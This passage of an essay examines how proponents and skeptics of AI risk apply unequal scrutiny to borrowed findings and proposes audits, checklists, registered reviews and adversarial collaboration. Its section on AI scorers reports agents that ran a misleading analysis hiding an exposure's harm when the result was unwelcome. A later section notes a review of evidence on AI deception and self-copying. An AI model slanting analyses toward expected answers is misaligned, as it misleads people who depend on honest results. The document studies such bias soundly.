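| | Reassuring findings with a caveat | Alarming findings with a caveat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponents | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Skeptics | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

Each camp adds more caveats to findings it doesn't like than to findings it does, and the gap is twice as large for proponents. That would mean proponents are twice as biased only if reassuring and alarming findings deserve caveats equally often.

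Suppose instead that the reassuring findings in the sample are somewhat weaker than the alarming ones, so a fair writer would add caveats to them 10 percentage points more often. Proponents add them 30 points more often, so their bias is 20 points. Skeptics add them 15 points less often, so their bias is 25 points. Under this assumption, skeptics are the more biased camp, although the citations are the same.

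More generally, if reassuring findings deserve *q* points more caveats, proponents' bias is 30 − *q* and skeptics' bias is 15 + *q*. The two add up to 45 for any *q*, and this sum is the size of *d* in the statistical model.

| Extra caveats that reassuring findings deserve (*q*) | Proponents' bias | Skeptics' bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 points | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 7.5 points | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
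| 10 points | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 30 points | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The audit could therefore show that the camps use different standards without anyone judging the quality of the findings. It couldn't show which camp is to blame, and the table is even consistent with one camp being perfectly fair. "Bias" here also means only a departure from the treatment the findings warrant. It needn't be unreasonable, since people with different prior beliefs can have good reasons to doubt different findings.

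The sum of the two camps' biases stays at 45 points only if both camps cite the same findings. Suppose proponents cite weak reassuring findings, which deserve 25 points more caveats than the alarming ones they cite, while skeptics cite strong reassuring findings, which deserve only 5 points more. Proponents' bias is then 5 points and skeptics' is 20, for a sum of 25. The sample should therefore include equal numbers of citations from each camp for every finding.

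Statisticians often use odds instead of percentage points, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Proponents' odds of adding a caveat are 3.5 times as high for reassuring findings as for alarming ones, while skeptics' odds are about 1.8 times as high for alarming findings as for reassuring ones. The product of the two ratios is about 6.4, and it stays constant when the quality of the findings changes.

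The audit would also measure the total of the two gaps much more precisely than it could rank the camps. With 200 citations in each of the four groups, the total of 45 points has a margin of error of about 13 points, or more if citations by the same author or of the same finding tend to be alike. That leaves no real doubt that the standards differ. The 15-point difference between the gaps has the same margin of error, so it could be from about 2 to 28 points, before accounting for quality.

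Any error in *q* then counts twice in the difference between the camps, because raising *q* by one point lowers proponents' estimated bias by one point and raises skeptics' by one. If the auditors estimate that *q* is zero, with a margin of error of 10 points, the margin on that difference grows to about 24 points. A 15-point difference would then be very weak evidence of which camp is more biased.

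To assign blame, the auditors therefore need a rating of the findings' quality that doesn't come from either camp. They could ask specialists in each source field whether a fair citation of each finding would need a caveat. If the specialists say yes for 50% of the reassuring findings and 40% of the alarming ones, *q* is 10. There is some reason to trust such ratings of experiments, since *Pandora's Box*, a summary of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study, reports that experts predicted well which findings would replicate.

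Counting citations would be easier, but *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* gives one reason not to rely on the counts, and papers that fail to replicate can be cited more often than those that replicate. The auditors also shouldn't use the number of caveats specialists include in their own papers, because people who cite studies that failed to replicate rarely mention the failure.

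Specialists can rate a source result and its standing in their field, but they have less authority over whether it transfers to AI. An economist can say how well the theory of delegation describes managers and workers, but proponents and skeptics disagree about whether it describes people and superhuman machines, and there may be no neutral expert on that question. For caveats about transfer, the auditors might have to report the total without saying how much of it belongs to each camp.

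## Symmetric checklists and blind judgment of methods

A citation audit can detect a double standard only after people have published. To prevent one, people can write a list of questions before they know whether a finding supports their view, and then ask the same questions about every finding they borrow. The evidence that this could help comes mostly from experiments on how scientists review each other's work.

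### Identical methods, different results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a fictitious study to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviorist psychology, and 67 of them returned reviews. The study tested whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it. Critics of behaviorism said they do, and behaviorists denied it. Every reviewer read the same description of the methods. Some then saw results that supported behaviorism, some saw the same graph with two labels swapped, and some saw no results at all. (Two other groups saw ambiguous results.)

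| | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the methods (0 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Recommendation to publish (0 to 6) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Reviewers who noticed an error | 3 of 12 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Mahoney had made the error by accident, writing that the researchers divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Reviewers who disliked the results were the most likely to notice it. This suggests that hiding the results makes reviewers fairer, but not as careful as a hostile reader. The comparison isn't exact, because reviewers who saw results also saw a table listing twelve children, which gave them a second clue.

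These groups were small, but a larger experiment found a similar pattern in medicine. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes how 210 reviewers judged two versions of a clinical trial, one in which the treatment worked and one in which it made no difference. The reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. They scored the methods section 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, though the two sections were identical, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. Economists also rate a study as lower in quality if it finds no effect, even when its sample size and precision are the same, according to *The Null Result Penalty* by Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024). Journal editors did so about as much as PhD students.

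The medical and economic experiments tested for a preference for positive results, which could help either camp. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested something closer to the AI-risk debate by asking parapsychologists and skeptics to judge a study of telepathy. Both groups rated studies higher when they agreed with them. The skeptics did so slightly more, though the difference was only marginally significant, according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of the dispute over violent video games, the believers in harm showed the larger gap, rating a study that found harm 4.71 and one that didn't 3.21, while skeptics rated them 3.36 and 4.15. So neither believing in a danger nor doubting it is reliably associated with more bias.

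The effect on what journals publish may be smaller. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts and estimated that positive results raised the odds of publication by a factor of 1.30. The confidence interval, 0.87 to 1.96, includes both no effect and a near doubling of the odds.

### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for reducing bias. Some people were asked to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider how they would have judged a study if it had come out the other way. According to MacCoun, the second instruction eliminated the tendency to rate studies higher when their results were welcome, while the first did not. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. The paper reports two experiments with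 150 people. Considering the opposite also worked better in the second, which was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

A proponent could apply this test to the coherence argument. If von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem had seemed to show that capable AI won't maximize anything, would the proponent have checked whether it assumes complete preferences?

Considering the opposite doesn't always work as well. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a company's supplier after seeing a high score for its past performance. The technique lowered some of their inflated ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on others.

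### Hiding the result

Physicists have a stricter method. In *Blind analysis* (2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recall that Richard Feynman and others noticed that new measurements of physical constants were closer to the published values than they should have been, given the size of the measurement errors. Physicists presumably looked for mistakes only until they got the number they expected.

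In a blind analysis, a computer program alters the data so the researchers can't see their real result until they finish the analysis. Suppose the published value is 5.4 and the new data give 5.0. The program secretly adds 0.7, so the researchers see 5.7. They can still find bugs and discard faulty readings, but they can't tell whether a correction moves them toward the published value. Once they have settled every choice, the program subtracts the 0.7. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that this takes at least two parties, one to blind the data and one to analyze them.

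Journals can do something similar with manuscripts. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes a pilot at *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers provisionally accept or reject a paper after reading only its background and methods. They then see the results and check that the researchers did what they had said they would.

For a borrowed model, one person could write out the assumptions and another could judge them without seeing the conclusion. For example, an economist who doesn't know whether the model makes races look dangerous could judge how plausible it is that caution always slows an AI developer down. This is harder when the result is famous, because anyone who follows the debate will recognize it, or when the assumptions give the conclusion away. In those cases, considering the opposite is the best substitute.

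### Tools for grading evidence

Medicine has well-developed tools for asking the same questions of every study. Panels that write treatment guidelines often use GRADE, which rates a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Raters then lower the grade for any of five reasons:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
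- results that disagree with each other
- imprecise estimates
- signs that researchers left unfavorable results unpublished
- *indirectness*, which means that the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones the panel cares about

They can also raise the grade, for instance if the effect is very large. PROBAST, a tool for assessing models that predict patients' health, has raters judge separately whether a model is biased and whether it applies to the patients in question.

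Indirectness is medicine's name for doubt about a transfer assumption. For example, a drug that works in adults may not work in children. Raters usually lower the grade by only one or two levels for indirectness, which makes sense when the gap is between adults and children. A theorem has no sample and no imprecision, so nearly all the doubt about applying it to AI is doubt about transfer. If a correct theorem started at "high," it would end up no worse than "low," even if it had nothing to do with AI. The grade also wouldn't show which assumption fails.

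Under GRADE's 2021 guidance on models, raters judge a model's inputs as well as the model itself. This works for an epidemic model, whose infection rates come from data, but nobody has comparable data on how much rival AI developers would mind losing to each other.

### A checklist for borrowed findings

A checklist for the AI-risk debate therefore needs to go into more detail about transfer. These eight questions can be asked of a theorem, a model or an experiment:

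1. Does the source result, read with its assumptions, establish what the argument needs?
2. Has anyone independent replicated it, or confirmed the proof or model?
3. Do specialists in its own field agree about it?
4. Does the writer state what has to be true of AI for it to carry over?
5. Is there evidence for those assumptions apart from the result itself?
6. Does the conclusion survive reasonable changes to the assumptions?
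7. Does the writer report results from the same field that point the other way?
8. Is the conclusion about AI no stronger than the result supports?

The answer to each question is yes, partly or no, with a reason. The coherence argument fails the first question because the theorem assumes half of what the argument is supposed to establish.

The table applies the checklist to two borrowed claims, one alarming and one reassuring. The alarming claim, based on *Racing to the Precipice*, is that competition leads AI developers to neglect safety and so makes disaster more likely. The reassuring claim, based on Hanson's reading of principal-agent theory, is that people who delegate to smarter AI are unlikely to lose far more than they gain.

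| Question | Race model | Principal-agent theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establishes the premise | Yes. Competing teams give up safety to win | Partly. Economists haven't found smarter agents to be a bigger problem, but have rarely studied agents smarter than their principals |
| 2. Replicated or confirmed | Yes. Later models also find that competition can add risk | Yes. Many models produce modest rents |
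| 3. Agreement in the field | Partly. Later models disagree about secrecy | Partly. Few results hold for contracts in general |
| 4. Transfer assumptions stated | Yes. One is that caution slows a team down | Partly. Critics had to point out that principals in these models know all their agents' options |
| 5. Evidence for them | Partly. Safety tests take time, but some safety work also makes AI more useful | Partly. People can foresee what an AI might do on simple tasks, but less so on hard ones |
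| 6. Survives changes | No. With five teams that know nobody's capability, the risk drops from 60% to zero if they mind losing much less | No. One shortcut the principal doesn't know about can cost more than all the gains |
| 7. Contrary results reported | Partly. The graphs leave out teams that mind losing much less than disaster | Partly. Hanson lists things that make delegation harder, but relies on his own judgment that AI won't make them much worse |
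| 8. Conclusion no stronger | Partly. The model shows that this can happen, but not that it will | No. The basic model rules out large losses by assumption |

With two points for a yes and one for a partly, the race model gets 10 out of 16 and principal-agent theory gets 7. The individual answers are more useful than the totals. Both imports fail question 6, for example, so proponents who reject Hanson's argument because its models are brittle, and skeptics who make that complaint about the race model, should apply it to both.

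### How a checklist can go wrong

The choice of questions can decide the result. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman designed the race model for AI, which helps it on questions 1 and 4. A skeptic could reasonably add a ninth question about whether anyone has tested the theory on real organizations. Economists have tested principal-agent theory on real firms and workers, but nobody has tested the race model on real AI developers. Adding this question would make the scores 10 and 9, and dropping question 4 as well would make them 8 and 8. The two camps should therefore agree on the questions before they choose which findings to score.

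Scorers can also be lenient. If a skeptic changed three of principal-agent theory's answers from "partly" to "yes," the theory would match the race model's score, and each change might look defensible. Dividing a judgment into criteria doesn't prevent leniency. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, researchers rated the reviews of their own papers. They rated reviews that recommended acceptance 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than reviews that recommended rejection, and about a point higher, out of five, on specific criteria such as how well the reviewer had understood the paper.

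Mahoney found signs of the same problem. Among reviewers who saw clearly positive or negative results, ratings of the methods correlated at 0.94 with the final recommendation, so an overall impression may have driven both. Scorers could reduce this effect by answering question 1 for every finding before starting question 2, as some teachers do when grading exams.

People from both camps should score each finding and publish their scores separately instead of averaging them. They should also expect to disagree. Mahoney's reviewers predicted that their ratings of the methods would agree at a level of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual level was 0.03.

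A third danger is false balance. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, considering the opposite may work partly because people split the difference, or become less certain and choose something in the middle. That helps if they started out too extreme, but it is a mistake if the evidence is lopsided. Suppose a study that supports a hypothesis has a 90% chance of being sound, and a study against it has a 20% chance. As in the earlier Bayesian example, a sound study reports the truth and an unsound one is equally likely to come out either way. A reader who began at 50% should end up at 93%, but one who splits the difference stays at 50% and may think that is fair.

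Both camps can use the same checklist and still require different amounts of evidence before acting. Under MacCoun's formula, a person should act once the probability of danger reaches the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed danger. Someone who thinks missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act at 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should wait for 50%. MacCoun considers such unequal standards defensible if people are open about them. But they apply only to yes-or-no decisions, and can't justify rating the same evidence as stronger or weaker.

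### AI models as scorers

An AI model could apply the checklist to thousands of borrowed findings, which no panel of specialists has time to do. But AI models can also judge evidence by whether its conclusion matches their expectations.

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave invented data to four AI agents in 1,800 runs. In the medical task, the agents used 20,000 patient records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The data were the same each time, but Yang called the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X." All four agents had already rated alcohol as the most likely cause of the three and vaccination as the least likely.

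In these data, the exposure did cause cancer. An agent could hide much of the harm by running the wrong analysis, which adjusted for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred this analysis in 6% of runs about alcohol and 66% of runs about vaccination. After first running the correct analysis, it ran on average about one more command when the exposure was alcohol and more than four when it was vaccination. Similarly, the volunteers waited longer over a saliva test when they didn't like the result.

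An agent might have had legitimate reasons to analyze vaccines and alcohol differently. To test this, Yang made a second set of data in which the exposure was harmless and the same wrong adjustment made it look harmful. In the first set, GLM-5.2 had preferred the wrong analysis in 72% of runs about vaccination and 40% of runs about alcohol. In the second, it did so in 20% of runs about alcohol and none about vaccination. That reversal is hard to explain unless the agent favored whichever analysis gave the expected answer. The evidence against Claude is weaker, because it never preferred the wrong analysis in the second set.

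More specific instructions helped. GLM-5.2 correctly found harm in every run about alcohol, but in only 12% of runs about vaccination. The vaccination figure rose to 28% when Yang specified that the task was to estimate the exposure's total effect, and to 46% when Yang also pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure. A detailed checklist might help in the same way, but the remaining gap of 54 points is very large.

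GPT-5.6 Sol did much better. It never preferred the wrong analysis in either set of medical data, and Yang found that it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the results. Its conclusions about election fraud still shifted somewhat toward its prior view of the country.

Giving a model an identity can also bias it. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) assigned political or social identities to eight models. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to evaluate evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited their assigned politics. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed. Anyone using a model to score borrowed findings should therefore avoid telling it which camp they belong to, and shouldn't rely on an instruction to be neutral.

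AI scorers are at least easier to test than people. Mahoney had to give different versions of his manuscript to different reviewers, because anyone who read two would have noticed. An AI can judge two versions in separate sessions without remembering the first. Researchers could write 50 fictitious models of AI development, each with an alarming and a reassuring version that rest on equally plausible assumptions, and see whether a scorer rates the two versions alike. The models would have to be fictitious because an AI has probably been trained on arguments about the real ones. For the same reason, a scorer that passed the test might still be biased about *Racing to the Precipice* or Hanson's essay.

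## Pre-registered reviews of borrowed literatures

To score a checklist item on whether a writer left out results that point the other way, the scorer has to know what else the source field has found, usually from a literature review. Reviewers can be selective too, for example by dropping studies after seeing their results. In a *pre-registered review*, they publish their question, search method, inclusion rules and grading criteria before they see the results, so readers can later check whether they kept to the plan.

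Carlier and Davidson's review of principal-agent theory, which found only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent, would have benefited from such a plan. A LessWrong moderator who chose the post for a wider audience praised it, but was concerned that much of its conclusion rests on papers Carlier and Davidson didn't find. They had mentioned "extensive searching," but the moderator wanted them to describe the search as a systematic review would, so that readers could repeat it and notice gaps. Readers can't check that such papers are rare without knowing where the reviewers looked and what they looked for.

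### What a protocol fixes

Reviewers call their plan a *protocol*. It should settle:

1. *The question.* If it is vague, reviewers can later choose the version that gives the answer they want.
2. *The places to search.* Journal databases leave out the forums where much of the AI-risk debate happens.
3. *The search terms.* Different fields have different names for the same problem, so reviewers need to list synonyms.
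4. *The inclusion rules.* As *Establishing a Minimum Dataset for Prospective Registration of Systematic Reviews* points out, reviewers who set these before they know the available studies have less opportunity to select studies by their findings.
5. *The quality grading.* This covers the grading tool, and whether two people will grade each study independently.
6. *The synthesis.* Reviewers might average the effects that studies found, or sort the studies into a table.
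7. *The meaning of each possible result.* It is harder to explain away an unwelcome result after agreeing in advance what it would mean.

*COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of what causes disease, allows reviewers to adapt a pre-registered protocol to the number and type of studies they find, but not to what those studies concluded.

Medical reviewers can register protocols on PROSPERO, a free public database that opened in 2011. It is for reviews of health outcomes, so people reviewing AI risk need to register elsewhere, such as on the Open Science Framework. PRISMA is a checklist for *reporting* a review. Under the version that Seaborn (2025) reproduces in *ChatGPT and U(X)*, authors should report, for example, their inclusion criteria and whether the people who assessed bias worked independently. A review can follow PRISMA even if its authors planned nothing in advance. A *registered report*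 goes further than registration, because a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

### Does registration change what researchers report?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

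That makes it impossible to separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000, such as new reporting standards or a smaller supply of effective new drugs. Kaplan and Irvin give one piece of evidence that registration mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success.

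But registration can't have shaped most of these trials from the start. By Kaplan and Irvin's dates, 18 of the 25 received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000. The researchers may have registered those trials before seeing the results, but only after planning them.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may come from researchers choosing registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Other psychologists later compared 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but no lower share of positive results. So the benefit of registered reports may come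 mostly from the journal's commitment to publish whatever the researchers find, which ordinary preregistration doesn't provide.

*Registered reports* describes how the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a version of this format in the mid-1970s, in another field where believers and skeptics distrusted each other's results. A comparison of papers over 17 years suggests that his version reduced questionable research practices, though the evidence is circumstantial.

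The evidence so far is about experiments, and there is less about reviews. According to *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews*, reviews with a protocol published in advance tend to meet more quality standards, but their reports don't seem to be more complete. These reviews may meet more standards simply because careful reviewers are more likely to write protocols.

### How often reviewers depart from their protocols

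In *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication*, Siebert et al. (2023) compared 194 medical reviews with their protocols. Half came from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous health reviews. Siebert et al. found changes to the planned patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes or types of study in 55% of the Cochrane reviews and 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in disclosure was much larger, with Cochrane reviewers failing to report 43% of their changes and the other reviewers 96%.

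Since 2008, Cochrane has told its reviewers to report changes to their plans, and its editors later began checking. The comparison isn't an experiment, but it suggests that such rules improve the reporting of changes more than they improve adherence to the plan.

Estimates of how often reviewers depart from their protocols vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. In *Comparison of non-Cochrane systematic reviews and their published protocols*, Koensgen, Rombey and colleagues (2019) counted any difference in methods and found at least one in 92.5% of 80 reviews. About half had a major difference. In *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010) counted only changed outcomes and found them in 22% of 288 Cochrane reviews. Psychology reviews have the same problem. Of 35 preregistered reviews in *Transparency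 in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses*, 34% had changed their outcomes of interest, usually without saying so.

A departure from the registered plan isn't necessarily biased, since reviewers may drop an outcome because no study measured it. Siebert et al. also cite a 2016 study by Tricco and colleagues that found no significant link between changed outcomes and favorable conclusions, though its sample may have been too small to detect one. The best practice is to list the changes. *Neurophysiological and Psychophysical Biomarkers for Predicting Spinal Cord Stimulation Treatment Response*, a medical review from September 2026, lists seven, including a planned statistical analysis that wasn't feasible.

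### Existing reviews of AI risk

Most systematic reviews of AI risk collect risks without testing the arguments for them. *The risks associated with artificial general intelligence* summarizes 16 peer-reviewed articles, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the risks in 86 documents. The largest review, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), now lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Keyword searches can miss many relevant documents. Database searches found only 21 of the first 43 documents included in the repository, and the other 22 came from following citations and asking experts.

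In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies on eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three people scored each study, and fixed rules turned the scores into a verdict. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible," meaning that the evidence for it has serious limitations, not that it is improbable.

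Uuk and colleagues gave priority to influential studies instead of trying to find them all. They argue that a keyword search would work badly because most of the research appears in preprints and reports without standard indexing terms. That is a fair point, but the selection can decide the verdict. They assessed only two studies of self-copying, one for and one against, and so called that property "speculative." Their rules would have made it "weakly plausible" without the negative study and "weakly implausible" without the positive one.

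They acknowledge that influential studies tend to report striking positive results, but say this bias runs against their main finding, since even a selection skewed toward positive results produced only weak support. This argument justifies their use of "weakly" but not of "plausible." Under their rules, a few overlooked negative studies could change the direction of a verdict.

In the skeptical review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) instead included only papers indexed in two academic databases, expecting these to be better argued. They read 81 papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support. But they also cite an earlier review's observation that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their criticism may be right about the 81 papers, but proponents can reply that the rule excluded many of their best arguments. It also excluded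 careful criticism of those arguments, such as Thornley's post on coherence.

Neither review mentions a registered protocol in its methods section. Registration would have shown whether the reviewers chose their selection rule before they knew what it would leave out, though it wouldn't have made either rule correct.

One registered review of existential risk, *Solving the Right Problem*, is under way. The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute are collecting descriptions of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They searched the Alignment Forum as well as academic databases, and they invite experts to suggest missing documents. To be included, a document must develop such a scenario or classify scenarios, so a paper that only argues against one might not qualify. The review should show what proponents fear, but it isn't designed to test whether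 they are right.

These reviews examine what people have written about AI, and none covers a borrowed literature. A dispute like the one between Hanson and Christiano, however, depends on what economists have written about employers and workers.

### A protocol for the principal-agent literature

Researchers could conduct a registered review of whether the principal-agent literature contains models in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off, which is the question behind Carlier and Davidson's search.

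An agent could count as more capable than the principal if it reasons better or has options the principal doesn't know about. An agent's ordinary private information, such as knowing how hard it worked, shouldn't count, because nearly every model in the field includes it.

Whether someone is "worse off" depends on the comparison. In the earlier example of a programmer's contract, a client whose programmer is better at getting bad work past the tests is worse off than with a less capable programmer, but better off than with no programmer. The reviewers should record both comparisons, because a proponent could use the first to answer "yes" and a skeptic could use the second to answer "no".

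**Searching.** The reviewers would search economics databases and working papers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives "agency dilemma" and "incentive problem" as other names for the principal-agent problem. The reviewers could combine these with terms for a gap in ability, such as "unawareness" and "bounded rationality."

They also need to watch for models in which the principal is the more capable party. Carlier and Davidson mention research on "exploitative" contracts, in which a firm profits from its customers' mistakes. Economists usually call the firm the principal and the customer the agent, so a search for capable agents would miss these models. They may still help explain what happens when one party outsmarts the other. But the more capable party writes the contract in these models, whereas people would presumably write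 it when they delegate to AI, so the protocol should group these models separately.

Before registering, the reviewers could test whether their search finds the two papers that Carlier and Davidson found. They could also estimate how many papers it misses by asking economists who haven't seen the results to name relevant models. Suppose the search finds 20 models and the economists name 10. If 8 of those 10 are among the 20, the search found 80% of the models the economists know, which suggests a total of about 25. If only 4 are, the estimate is 50. The true number is probably higher in both cases, since economists and databases are both more likely to turn up well-known papers. Even so, reporting that the search found 20 of about 25 models is much more informative than saying it was extensive.

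Most models rule out any deal that would leave the principal worse off than no deal, because they assume the principal would refuse it. Suppose the reviewers find 400 models, only 20 of which allow the principal to end up worse off than with no deal, and this happens in 15 of those 20. A skeptic could say that it happens in fewer than 4% of models, and a proponent could say 75%. For this comparison, the protocol should specify that the denominator includes only models that allow this outcome.

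Even the 75% wouldn't be the probability of a loss in real life, because economists choose which models to write and may neglect the most obvious disasters, as Garrett suggested.

**Combining the models.** Medical reviewers can average the results of several trials because the trials estimate the same quantity. The size of a loss in a theoretical model depends on numbers the theorist chose. The hidden shortcut in the programmer's contract cost the client $100,000 only because that figure was chosen for the example, so averaging it with a $50 loss from another model would be meaningless.

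The reviewers should instead tabulate which assumptions lead to a loss. They could record whether the principal knows the agent's options, whether anyone can enforce the contract, and whether agents compete for the work, since competition can remove an agent's rent. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents *will* get some rents, and changed this to *could* after a commenter raised the point about competition. Two economists could then check each proof independently and grade how well its result holds when the assumptions change.

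**Interpreting the results.** The protocol could include a table like this one:

| Result | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Very few models allow the principal to end up worse off than with no deal | Economists have hardly studied the question, so the lack of such losses in the literature is no evidence of safety |
| Many allow it, but it rarely happens | Hanson has better grounds for asking proponents why AI would be different |
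| Many allow it, and it often happens | Skeptics can no longer cite the literature as reassurance |
| It depends almost entirely on one assumption | The two sides should argue about whether that assumption holds for AI |

### Prior knowledge and transfer

Anyone qualified to do this review already knows some of the results. Carlier and Davidson describe a model in which a worker hurts an employer by inflating short-term performance at the expense of future profits, which the employer doesn't realize is possible. Someone who has read their post has good reason to think the answer to the main question is at least partly yes, and could write inclusion rules that keep or exclude that model.

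Medical reviewers have the same problem. *The score after 10 years of registration of systematic review protocols*, which found that only 38% of the reviews it sampled had a protocol, discloses that its own search and a trial of its selection process came before registration. In a small literature with a few famous papers, reviewers may be unable to avoid knowing some of the papers before they register. They can list the papers they already know and report separately on the ones the search adds. They can also commit to applying the same rules to papers published over the next two years, whose results nobody knows yet.

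Registration also can't settle whether the findings apply to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) borrows from the theory of delegation but warns that monitoring might fail if AI agents act at great speed and scale, and that it is unclear how fines or social disapproval would work on them. If the review found that principals lose little when they can monitor and punish their agents, that would be reassuring about AI only if people can also monitor and punish AI agents. Evidence that they can has to come from AI systems and the institutions that oversee them, not from the economics literature.

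Reviewers also choose a literature before they write any protocol. Carlier and Davidson suggest that military security may offer closer parallels than economics, since guards have assassinated the leaders they were supposed to protect. Reviewers could follow a protocol on principal-agent theory perfectly and never look at those cases.

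## Adversarial collaboration between the two camps

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what each result would mean. Opponents can dismiss a registered review by saying that its authors chose the wrong question or rules, but that is harder to say when the opponents helped choose them.

### How the method works

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an adversarial collaboration and provides a protocol for future ones. The collaboration addressed a disagreement about the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky had described Linda to participants as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most participants judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which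 cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" had misled some of them, since "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group. He predicted that people asked how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and *are* active in the feminist movement" wouldn't make the mistake, while Kahneman predicted they would. Both expected the mistake to disappear when the question asked about "bank tellers *who are*" feminists. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

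Different people estimated each number, and these were the averages:

| Women out of 100 | Experiment 1 (one unrelated question) | Experiment 2 (no unrelated questions) | Experiment 3 (five unrelated questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| With "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| With "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| With "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, Kahneman correctly predicted the result for "and are," but both men wrongly predicted the result for "who are." Each then proposed one more experiment. When Hertwig removed the unrelated question, people no longer made the mistake with his wording. When Kahneman added more unrelated questions and asked people to rank the answers first, they made the mistake again.

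Each man's own experiment supported his view, but neither had expected the unrelated questions to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people don't always rely on the stereotype. They still disagreed about why. Chandrashekar et al. (2021) repeated part of the study with 1,032 people in a preregistered replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, they found the mistake again for Linda but not for a second character, and found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

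The protocol includes these rules:

- Before the study, each side says which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret results that go against it. The arbiter records the answers.
- Both sides accept that the first study won't settle the matter, and each may propose one more.
- The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
- Everyone signs the paper. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, within a length limit.

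The first rule works against asymmetric scrutiny. People can still criticize a study's methods after an unwelcome result, but anyone can check whether they raised the same criticism before they knew the result.

### Results in other fields

Mellers and her coauthors thought the method was new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had done something similar with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Latham and Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people commit more to goals they help to set. Much of the difference came from their instructions. Latham's experimenters gave people reasons for the goals they assigned, while Erez's only stated them.

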